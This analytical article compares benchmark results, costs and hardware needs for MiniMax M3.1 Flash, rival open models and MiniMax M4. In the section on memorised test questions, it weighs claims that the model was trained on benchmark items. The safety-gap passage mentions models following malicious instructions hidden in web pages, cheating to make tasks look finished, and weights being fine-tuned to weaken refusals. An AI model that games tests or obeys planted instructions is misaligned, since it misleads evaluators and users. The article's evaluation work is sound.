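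MiniMax also named six cloud companies: Together AI, Fireworks, Nebius, Baseten, Modal and DigitalOcean. A few hours after the announcement, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* listed only one of them, Together AI, and three hosts that MiniMax had not named. Of those three, Parasail listed its precision as 8-bit and InferenceNet as 4-bit. The 8-bit label could mean that Parasail rounds intermediate results less, but not that its weights are more accurate, because MiniMax released the experts only in 4 bits.

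## What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis has published the most detailed outside results for M3.1 Flash. On launch day, the firm gave the model 42 points on its Intelligence Index, 13 more than M3, according to *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云* (熵野, 2026). At least one later press report gives 43. In November, Artificial Analysis listed M3.1 Flash at 29 and M3 at 19, both lower because the firm had moved to a harder version of the index.

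### What the Intelligence Index measures

The index is a weighted average of a model's scores on several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October, eight days after the launch of M3.1 Flash. It has nine tests, one of which counts as two components:

| Test | Weight | Task | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 tasks from long business projects | Rating against other models |
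| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 workflows across business apps | Share of objectives met |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 tasks on long professional documents | Meeting every criterion |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 changes to open-source software | Whether a maintainer would accept the change |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 command-line tasks | Passing every check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 scientific research tasks | Passing every check |
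| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems | Correct answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 questions from a revised Humanity's Last Exam | Correct answers |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 factual questions | Correct answers |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | The same 3,000 questions | Not giving wrong answers |

Artificial Analysis runs the models itself and uses the same harness for every model on a given agentic test. For AA-Briefcase, the firm computes an Elo rating, the system chess players use, and converts it into a score:

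score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000 and therefore scores 25%.

Version 5 of the index is especially hard for open-weight models. In the first results, none of them scored above 28% on FrontierCode 2.0 or above 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and these two tests together make up 30% of the index.

### Why a score needs its version

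| Model | Version 4.0 (January–June 2026) | Version 4.1 (June–August) | Version 4.3.2 (September–October) | Version 5.0.1 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 and M2.1 | – | 34 or less | – | – |
| M2.5 | 42 | 34 | – | – |
| M2.7 | 50 | 38 | – | – |
| M3 | 55 | 44 | 29 | 19 |
| M3.1 Flash | – | – | 42 | 29 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. M2.5 and M3.1 Flash both scored 42, but M2.5 was 10 points behind M3 on version 4.1, and M3.1 Flash was 13 points ahead of M3 on version 4.3.2. M2 came out when the index was on version 3, and it ranked first among open-weight models on that version, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, as Globaia notes, so Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress. The selective re-scoring is probably also why the M2 models have no version 5 scores.

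M3's score fell from 55 to 44 within eight days in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which replaced two agentic tests with harder ones and gave agentic tasks more weight. Scores also changed in August, rising slightly when the firm switched to newer models for marking answers. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which M3 had scored 93%, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf.

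In version 5, M3.1 Flash's lead over M3 shrank from 13 points to 10 but grew from 45% to 53% of M3's score, so the smaller point gap doesn't mean the models became more similar.

### The component scores at launch

Artificial Analysis measured 73% for M3.1 Flash on AutomationBench-AA, 53% on SciCode and 48% on Humanity's Last Exam. With the weights that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3, these and the AA-Omniscience results account for nearly half of the launch score:

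| Component | Weight | Score | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 73% | 3.7 |
| SciCode | 10% | 53% | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 48% | 4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 56.2% | 5.6 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 7.2% | 0.4 |
| Six other tests together | 60% | about 37% on average | 22.3 |

The result on AutomationBench-AA is almost 11 points higher than the 62.2 that MiniMax reported for AutomationBench. Both scores come from version 1.0.6 of the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks, limits the model to 50 turns and gives partial credit, so a model that meets three of a task's four objectives gets 75% for it. MiniMax didn't specify in its launch post whether it counted only fully completed tasks. If it did, its score would be lower.

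A task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. M3.1 Flash therefore broke guardrails in at most 27% of the tasks. MiniMax's description of the model as "among the top performers" on AutomationBench-AA is fair, since the best score in late October was 78%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis measured M3.1 Flash at 48% on Humanity's Last Exam, while MiniMax reported 43.4%, both without tools. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text questions, while the full exam has about 2,500, including some with images. If MiniMax used the full exam, the image questions could explain the whole difference only if M3.1 Flash got about 14% of them right. That seems low for a model trained to read images, so the grader or the reasoning setting probably differed too. M3 scored 37% in Artificial Analysis's test in June,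 before the grader changed.

SciCode tests whether a model can write the next function in a scientific program. MiniMax's comparison doesn't include it, and Artificial Analysis dropped it from version 5.

### What a hallucination rate of 93% means

AA-Omniscience tests how well a model answers factual questions without looking anything up, and whether it declines to answer instead of guessing. The test had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software when M3.1 Flash launched. Its instructions tell the model to answer only when it is confident, and to give no answer rather than a wrong one. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

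Artificial Analysis derives three measures from these marks:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know, leaving out the questions it answers correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark in 2025 despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

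熵野 gives an accuracy of 56.2% and a hallucination rate of 92.8% for M3.1 Flash, compared with 16.7% and 18.4% for M3. Out of 100 questions, that works out to:

| | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 17 | 56 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 41 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 68 | 3 |
| Net score | +1 | +16 |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 48% | 42% |

In June, Artificial Analysis found that M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions, with an accuracy of 15.0% and a hallucination rate of 16.1%. M3.1 Flash answers almost everything, despite the instructions, and gives far more correct and wrong answers than M3. When both models answer, M3.1 Flash is slightly more reliable.

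This change raised the Intelligence Index score by only about 0.2 points, because the rise in accuracy added 3.95 points and the rise in the hallucination rate subtracted 3.72. Nearly all of the 13-point improvement over M3 therefore came from other tests. The index's weighting also discourages guessing. If M3 had answered every question, it would have lost about 4 points for hallucination and needed about 41 more correct answers per 100 questions to make up for them.

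A model can reach high accuracy without answering every question. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 1.6 percentage points of M3.1 Flash's accuracy, and its hallucination rate was 37.6 points lower.

### When the hallucination rate matters

Which model is more useful for factual questions depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *c*, the value of 100 answers is

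M3: 16.7 − 15.3*c*

M3.1 Flash: 56.2 − 40.6*c*

M3.1 Flash is better than M3 when *c* is below about 1.6, but its value is negative when *c* is above 1.4, and M3's is negative when *c* is above 1.1. If wrong answers do much more harm than correct ones do good, as in medicine or law, neither model should answer questions this difficult from memory.

The comparison changes if the software has a backup, such as a web search, for when the model declines to answer. If the search were correct 90% of the time, M3 would get about 78 of 100 questions right and M3.1 Flash about 59, because M3.1 Flash almost never declines and the search would rarely run. A developer using M3.1 Flash would do better to have the software search before every factual answer than to wait for the model to decline.

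The risk is highest when nobody checks the answer and the model has no documents to work from, for example in a chatbot that answers questions about tax rules. It is lower in programming, where a compiler or a test will usually catch an invented function name. An agent can still act on false information before any check, for example by emailing a customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist.

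M3.1 Flash is more careful when it has data to consult. 熵野 describes a test by researchers at Plotly, a data visualisation company, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They gave models a simulated wind-power database with 20 million records and asked 43 business questions. Some had no answer in the data, such as how much solar power the company had generated. M3.1 Flash got 41 right, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it failed at most two of the unanswerable questions.

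The early version, Space Bunny, got 38 right, three fewer than M3.1 Flash. The researchers had also hidden five patterns in the data. Space Bunny found two of them, and M3.1 Flash found all five. The three extra correct answers could be chance, but together with the extra patterns they suggest that the released model is more thorough. It also took longer, with a median time per question of three minutes, up from 36 seconds.

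### Did M3.1 Flash memorise test questions?

Soon after the launch, Chinese developers began to suspect that M3.1 Flash had been trained on some of the benchmark questions. The suspicion came partly from 猫老板, a blogger who tests models with a private set of questions and adds new ones every month. 熵野 reports that the model got nearly full marks on the old questions and almost none on the new ones. It also solved some hard questions with about 10,000 tokens, although its average was more than 40,000. Both findings would fit memorisation, but the questions are private, so others can't check whether the new ones were harder.

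Another blogger, Binkg, altered a published AA-Omniscience question. The answer to the original is resource requirements planning, a long-range method that forecasts the number, location and size of new factories. Binkg changed the question to describe a medium-range method that forecasts the labour, equipment and capacity a production schedule needs, so the answer became rough-cut capacity planning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and Gemini 4 Argon gave the new answer, while M3.1 Flash gave the old one. 熵野 repeated the test in English and got the same result. When 熵野 translated the altered question into Chinese, M3.1 Flash answered correctly.

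The difference between languages suggests that M3.1 Flash had learned the concept but that the English wording triggered a familiar answer, which is consistent with memorisation. But the evidence is one question with very few attempts, and the two planning methods are easy to confuse. The question was also public, so MiniMax could have collected it by accident along with other web pages. Memorising published questions cannot explain most of the improvement, because Artificial Analysis had published only 600 of the 6,000 questions. Those could add at most 10 points to accuracy, which rose by 39.5.

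Binkg suggested that MiniMax had copied the private questions when Artificial Analysis tested M3 through MiniMax's API. This is technically possible, because any company that runs a model on its servers can record what users send. 熵野 points out that no request logs or training records support the accusation.

A greater willingness to guess probably doesn't fully explain the size of the increase. If M3.1 Flash did as well as M3 on the questions M3 answered definitely, it must have been right on about 58% of those that M3 declined or answered partly. Only about 52% of M3's definite answers were right, and a model should do worse on questions it is less sure about. So M3.1 Flash either learned many more facts than M3 or had seen some of the questions.

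Version 5 is a better check for memorisation than the altered question, because much of its content was new when it appeared. Artificial Analysis replaced SciCode and other tests, removed the 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience and added new ones. FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as version 5, after MiniMax had released the weights. A model that relied heavily on memorised questions should have lost more points than its competitors. M3.1 Flash lost 13 points, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which fell from 45 to 32.

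This makes widespread memorisation unlikely to be the main reason for M3.1 Flash's high index score. It doesn't rule out memorisation on AA-Omniscience alone, since the whole increase in accuracy there was worth only about 4 points. Comparing each model's accuracy on the old and new AA-Omniscience questions would be much more informative.

### Token use and measured speed

M3.1 Flash generated about 180 million output tokens in the launch version of the Intelligence Index, against a median of 99 million for its price class. Artificial Analysis compares proprietary models with others in their price class, and it probably treated M3.1 Flash as proprietary because MiniMax had not yet released the weights. M3.1 Flash used only 29% more tokens than the median for large open-weight models, which Artificial Analysis gave as 140 million in late October. It used 50% more than M3, which generated 120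 million, but cost less per task ($0.22 against $0.51 on the launch version) because its tokens are so much cheaper.

The additional tokens cancel out much of the improvement in speed. Artificial Analysis measured M3 at 105 tokens per second on MiniMax's API in late October. MiniMax reports a median of over 170 for M3.1 Flash, which would make it about 1.6 times as fast, well short of "nearly three times". MiniMax may have compared it with an earlier, slower M3 service. 凤凰网's *MiniMax M3.1实测* (2026) reports a user's measurement that roughly agrees with MiniMax's median. The preview version averaged about 160 tokens per second while building a blogging system, which took about 70 million tokens.

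In November, M3.1 Flash averaged 17.1 minutes per task on the index and M3 averaged 17.6, according to Artificial Analysis's page for MiniMax's own service. These times include generating output but not running tools. If M3.1 Flash still wrote 50% more tokens than M3, it must have produced them about 1.5 times as fast, close to the estimate above. Users got a first answer after 50 seconds of waiting and reasoning, compared with 92 seconds for M3. None of M3.1 Flash's requests failed in these measurements, while 0.9% of M3's did.

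Someone who switches from M3 to M3.1 Flash to finish long tasks sooner may therefore see little difference without also lowering the reasoning setting.

### Hands-on trials

Several Chinese outlets gave M3.1 Flash and a competitor the same prompts and compared the results by eye. 凤凰网 tested the preview version against Claude Opus 5.5, using prompts for animations, web pages and interactive graphics made entirely with code. The testers did not change the settings or select the best of several attempts. They judged M3.1 Flash roughly equal to Opus 5.5 on most of the design tasks. 爱范儿's *和 Opus 5.5 同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1 让 Flash 开始超纲了* (2026) describes a similar comparison.

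These trials show that the model can produce attractive work on the first attempt, which few benchmarks measure. They are weak evidence that it matches Opus 5.5, because the testers used only a handful of prompts and knew which model had made each result.

熵野 gave M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 two reference pictures and asked each for a four-second animation of a cat in armour facing a dragon. M3.1 Flash kept to the requested length and showed more movement, but its characters looked different from the pictures. DeepSeek's animation matched the pictures but ran for 6.2 seconds and mostly switched between two scenes. Neither model was clearly better, and each made only one attempt.

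### What outside testers have not covered

None of these tests measures the safety of M3.1 Flash, including how often it helps with dangerous requests, follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or cheats to make a task look finished. The guardrails in AutomationBench-AA come closest, but they concern mistakes in office work. Artificial Analysis publishes a Safety Index, which covers how models handle refusals, but the Intelligence Index doesn't include it.

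This gap matters more for M3.1 Flash than for a model available only through an API. MiniMax reports that M3.1 Flash can reproduce most of the known software vulnerabilities in CyberGym, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further to weaken its refusals. A safety test of MiniMax's own service would not cover these altered copies.

The outside tests also leave out OSWorld V2, BankerToolBench, CyberGym and DeepSWE, so the evidence on computer use and cybersecurity still comes from MiniMax's own scores.

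## How it compares with rival open models and with MiniMax M4

The closest rival to M3.1 Flash is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which came out two days earlier with the same context window and off-peak prices for new input and output. In late October, the DeepSeek model and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 both scored 32 on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest score of any models with released weights. M3.1 Flash scored 29.

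| Model | Total / active parameters | Context (tokens) | Input | Licence | Weights | Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 428 / 23 billion | 1 million | Text, images, video | MiniMax's own | Released | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 552 / 16 billion (8 billion for input) | 1 million | Text, images | MIT | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | – | – | Released | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / – | – | – | – | Promised by 27 July | – |
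| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – | Planned by 4 November | 46 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 / 27 billion | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 / 3 billion | 1 million | Multimodal | – | Released | – |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion / 66 billion | 1 million | Text, images | Proprietary | Planned | 47 |

A dash marks a detail that the makers and testers cited here do not give. The scores come from slightly different revisions of version 5 (5.0.1 for M3.1 Flash, 5.0.2 for M4 and the launch version for the others), so a difference of a point or two means little.

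### DeepSeek's split between reading and writing

DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September with an architecture meant to make repeated reading of long contexts cheaper, according to Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat. That version has an MIT licence, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists the October update under the same licence, with its weights on Hugging Face.

The model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, 智东西 reports. M3.1 Flash uses 23 billion for both. At two operations per active parameter, and leaving out attention, this gives:

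| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per input token | 46 billion | 16 billion |
| Operations per output token | 46 billion | 32 billion |
| 1 million new input and 100,000 output tokens | 50.6 quadrillion | 19.2 quadrillion |

The last row has the same number of new tokens as the example task in the section on prices. DeepSeek's model uses 62% less arithmetic for that row, mostly because reading takes it much less arithmetic.

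智东西 does not explain how the split works, but DeepSeek's September paper suggests one possibility. When a model reads its input, it keeps only the KV cache. An ordinary transformer must run every input token through all its layers because each layer stores its own keys and values. The paper describes layers that reuse keys and values from earlier ones. With this design, input tokens could stop partway through the stack, and only the tokens the model writes would need to go through every layer. A ratio of exactly two would fit a model whose input tokens stop halfway. The router could also pick fewer experts for input tokens.

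The saving matters most in prefill, so a user who submits a long new document should get the first word sooner. It matters less in decode, because a busy server reads most of the experts anyway and DeepSeek's model has 29% more parameters in total. With a single user, the chip does read fewer parameters per token, 16 billion instead of 23 billion.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs less memory than M3.1 Flash on a busy server because its cache is smaller. An earlier DeepSeek model, V4-Flash-0731, has 304 billion parameters and takes up 167 GB, according to Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*. At the same ratio of size to parameters, V4.1 Flash would take up about 303 GB, or 53 GB more than M3.1 Flash. But each token of context adds only 890 bytes to its cache, compared with about 38,900 bytes for M3.1 Flash with its index keys. Once a server holds more than about 1.4 million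 tokens of context (such as 14 conversations of 100,000 tokens), V4.1 Flash needs less memory overall. Below that, M3.1 Flash needs less, so it suits a small team with its own hardware.

### Which of the two to choose

On the index version in use when both models launched, DeepSeek's model scored 45 and M3.1 Flash scored 42. DeepSeek's model generated 17% more tokens (210 million against 180 million) but would have spent less time generating them. Artificial Analysis measured its output at 230 tokens per second, about a third faster than the median speed that MiniMax reports for M3.1 Flash.

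The average cost per task was $0.26 for DeepSeek and $0.22 for M3.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis used DeepSeek's peak prices of $0.30 and $1.20. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek would cost about $0.13 per task.

智东西 recommends DeepSeek's model for generating code and keeping cache costs down, and M3.1 Flash for long agentic tasks, automation across applications and development work involving images. 凤凰网 also says MiniMax's strengths are planning, tool use and workflows that span several systems.

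The advice on programming is well supported, since DeepSeek's model scores higher than M3.1 Flash on DeepSWE, and its 28% on FrontierCode 2.0 was the highest score of any open-weight model when version 5 of the index came out. The advice on long agentic tasks is more doubtful. These tasks consist mostly of cached input, for which MiniMax charges more than DeepSeek even at peak times, and M3.1 Flash's small lead on AutomationBench could be due to chance.

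The case for M3.1 Flash is stronger for operating a computer, where it led DeepSeek's model by 7.4 points on OSWorld V2, though the comparison may have used DeepSeek's September version. M3.1 Flash also accepts video, which DeepSeek's model does not, and is usually cheaper during Chinese office hours. DeepSeek's MIT licence is much simpler than MiniMax's for a company that wants to build the weights into a product.

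### GLM-5.3 and the Kimi models

GLM-5.3 matches DeepSeek's score, but it may be harder to host. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters, according to Willison. If Z.ai kept that size, the weights would take up about 424 GB at 4.5 bits per parameter, 70% more than M3.1 Flash's files. That is a lot of extra memory for a three-point lead over M3.1 Flash on the index, though GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher on CyberGym in MiniMax's own comparison.

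Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the weights by 27 July. At 4.5 bits each, the weights would take up about 1.6 TB, and holding them would require six B300 chips, while M3.1 Flash fits on one. M3.1 Flash still scored higher than K3 on both OSWorld V2 and CyberGym in MiniMax's launch comparison. No model with released weights scored above 32 in the first results for version 5, so K3 either scored no higher than that or was not included.

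Kimi K3.1 Pro is much stronger. It scored 46 on version 5, and its 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was the best result of any model, open or closed. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34%, against 13% for DeepSeek's model. But on FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 25.5%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. That put it about three tasks out of 132 behind DeepSeek's model, too small a gap to show which is better.

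Moonshot had not yet released the weights when Artificial Analysis published these results. 杨 reports that it planned to do so by 4 November. MiniMax cites SemiAnalysis measurements of "Kimi K3.1" on NVIDIA's GB300 chips in its M4 announcement, which suggests that outsiders can now run at least one K3.1 model, but not necessarily the Pro version. If the Pro weights are out, M3.1 Flash is 17 points rather than three behind the best open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware for a very large model has a clearly better choice.

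### Smaller models from Alibaba

People who want to run a model on their own computer may do better with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison called "a truly astonishing model," scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind GLM-5.2 and the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813.

Qwen 3.8 27B's 52 is not comparable with M3.1 Flash's 42 or 29, because the index has since become harder. The best way to compare the two models is through M3. At the end of July, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 a score of 50 and ranked it ahead of M3, so Qwen 3.8 27B was very probably ahead of M3 as well. M3.1 Flash later also beat M3, by a wide margin, so it is uncertain whether it or Qwen 3.8 27B ranks higher.

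The two models differ much more clearly in hardware requirements. At 4.5 bits per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B needs only about 15 GB for its weights, compared with 250 GB for M3.1 Flash. It probably does slightly more arithmetic per token, though. Its name lists no separate active parameter count, which in Alibaba's naming normally means that the model is dense and uses all 27 billion parameters for every token.

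A newer Qwen model also reduces the work per token. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) appeared on 4 December alongside a report that Alibaba had released Qwen4-35B-A3B as an open model, with multimodal input and a million tokens of context. By the same naming convention, it has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 20 GB, and the computer reads about 1.7 GB for each token. With 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth, the upper limit is about 59 tokens per second, compared with 10 to 12 for the 2-bit version of M3.1 Flash. A model this small probably stores fewer facts, so it would depend more on search.

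### The distance to closed models

In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index with 58 points, twice M3.1 Flash's 29. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, had 36. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, so the gap in December is probably larger.

On the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind, and the best model whose weights were already out is 26 behind. Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the index to private questions or hidden answers and also added harder scientific work, so the wider gap could mean that open-weight models had benefited more from public questions, or that they are weaker at science. The second explanation has some direct support, since Kimi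 K3.1 Pro is furthest behind on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

M3.1 Flash is far cheaper than the leaders, but some closed models offer a lot more for a moderate increase in cost:

| Model and reasoning setting | Index, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| M3.1 Flash | 29 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| MiniMax M4, max | 47 | $1.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
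| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |

Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs about 20 times as much per task as M3.1 Flash. At low effort, it costs twice as much as M3.1 Flash and still scores six points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol is the more serious competitor, because it nearly doubles M3.1 Flash's score for 2.6 times the cost. API customers who don't need the weights have good reason to try GPT-6.1 Sol before settling on M3.1 Flash for difficult work.

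### MiniMax M4

MiniMax announced M4 on the evening of 3 December. It has 2.74 trillion parameters, 6.4 times as many as M3.1 Flash, and uses 66 billion for each token. Outside China, it costs $0.80 per million tokens of new input, $3.10 for output and $0.05 for cached input. In China, the corresponding prices are 5, 20 and 0.3 yuan, according to 刘.

M4 seems to take the place of the "Pro" model that some people expected after M3.1 Flash. Both 智东西 and 凤凰网 wrote in October that they were looking forward to a MiniMax Pro, but neither quoted the company promising one. MiniMax gave the new model its own number, and neither 刘 nor TechNode connects it with the Pro name.

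MiniMax says M4 is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. Artificial Analysis gives it 47 points, one more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can fairly be called level with the best Chinese model. M4 is not yet open, but MiniMax plans to release the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode. M3.1 Flash's weights came out four days after its launch. Also on 4 December, TechNode reported that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model. If both companies hold back their largest models for longer, their Flash models will matter more to people who need downloadable weights.

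For now, M4 competes with closed models, and its position against them is weaker. GPT-6.1 Sol scored eight points higher in October and cost 27% less per task.

### How M4 uses less memory

MiniMax designed M4 around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to AI chips. All 68 of its attention layers use MSA2, a new version of sparse attention. MiniMax reports that the KV cache takes a quarter as much space per token as in "the previous version", and that prefill throughput is 4.48 times as high and decode throughput 8 times as high.

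Much of the saving probably comes from multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one key-value head. M3 has four per layer, so this change alone could shrink each layer's cache by a factor of four. M4's cache for a million tokens would take about 9 GB if MiniMax compared M4 with M3.1 Flash, or about 15 GB if it used M3 at 8 bits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still needs far less, under 1 GB.

A companion system, MFlashKV, moves most of the cache out of HBM and onto SSDs, which are much cheaper and much slower. This would be impractically slow with full attention, because the chip would have to fetch the whole cache from the SSD for every new token. Sparse attention needs only a few blocks. MFlashKV keeps the index and the most frequently used blocks in HBM. For the rest, M4 predicts which blocks a coming layer will select and loads them while the chip is still processing the previous layer.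 MiniMax says this hides the loading time completely, but does not say how often the prediction is wrong or how much delay a wrong prediction causes.

The design also helps with training. Reinforcement learning and evaluation took 30–40% of MiniMax's research compute, and much of the time in both goes to generating text, so faster generation allows more training with the same compute. MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning, and trained specialist models in 28 domains before merging them.

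MiniMax reports that, at 100 tokens per second per user, M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300, even though the 950DT has half the HBM and 13% of the computing power. This compares two different models as well as two chips, and MiniMax took the Kimi figures from SemiAnalysis, which may have used less specialised software. The result is reasonable evidence that M4 runs well on Chinese hardware, but it doesn't show how M4 would run on a GB300, which a buyer choosing between the chips would want to know.

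### Early trials of M4

The Chinese outlet ifanr (爱范儿) tried M4 before its release. In *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), its testers judged the model level with GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at building web interfaces, and somewhat behind Gemini 4 in general intelligence. They found the model's human faces crude.

In one trial, the tester asked M4 to edit a set of photographs in Lightroom Classic, which it had to operate by looking at the screen. M4 began slowly, editing one photograph at a time, then found the program's batch function and finished in 16 minutes. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had taken 40 minutes for the same number of photographs because it kept editing them one by one. In another trial, M4 took an hour and a half to build a ticket site with a view from each of nearly 50,000 stadium seats. A Chinese model of similar size had taken three and a half hours.

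These are single attempts, but the Lightroom trial shows how a stronger model can save time without generating tokens faster. M4 took fewer steps, although it averaged about 120 tokens per second in MiniMax's own coding tool, well below M3.1 Flash's advertised speed.

### What M4 leaves for M3.1 Flash

M3.1 Flash takes about as long as M4 to finish tasks. Artificial Analysis measured an average of 16.9 minutes per index task for M4, and 17.1 minutes for M3.1 Flash in November. The reason to choose the smaller model through MiniMax's API is its lower price.

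ifanr describes M4 as priced like a Flash model, which is misleading beside MiniMax's own. M4's new input and output cost more than five times as much as M3.1 Flash's, and its cached input 3.3 times as much. The example agentic task with 90% of its input cached costs $1.56 on M4 and $0.345 on M3.1 Flash. On the index tasks the ratio is smaller, about 3.6, probably because M4 uses fewer tokens.

Whether M4 is worth its higher price depends on how the work is checked. If a program checks every result for free, M4 has to succeed 3.6 times as often as M3.1 Flash to be cheaper per completed task. That is possible on very hard tasks, but not on tasks that M3.1 Flash already completes half the time.

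If a person does the checking, M4 becomes the cheaper choice much sooner. Suppose the two models' success rates had the same ratio as their index scores, 47 to 29. (The index is not a success rate, so this is only a rough guide.) With a checking cost of *c* dollars per attempt, M4 would be cheaper per completed task when

(1.74 + *c*) / 47 < (0.49 + *c*) / 29

which is true when *c* is above about $1.50. An employee who earns $30 an hour reaches that in three minutes. M3.1 Flash therefore suits large volumes of routine work with automatic checks, such as sorting support requests, extracting data from documents or making small code changes in a project with good tests. M4 suits work that someone has to read carefully.

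M3.1 Flash is also still the only one of the two models that customers can run, fine-tune or buy from another company. ModelIndex.ai listed five providers for it on the day MiniMax released the weights, while Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax as the only provider of M4. M3.1 Flash will remain easier to run even after MiniMax releases M4's weights. At 4.5 bits per parameter, M4's weights would take up about 1.5 TB, six times as much as M3.1 Flash's files, and would need at least six B300 chips, with almost no memory left for anything else.
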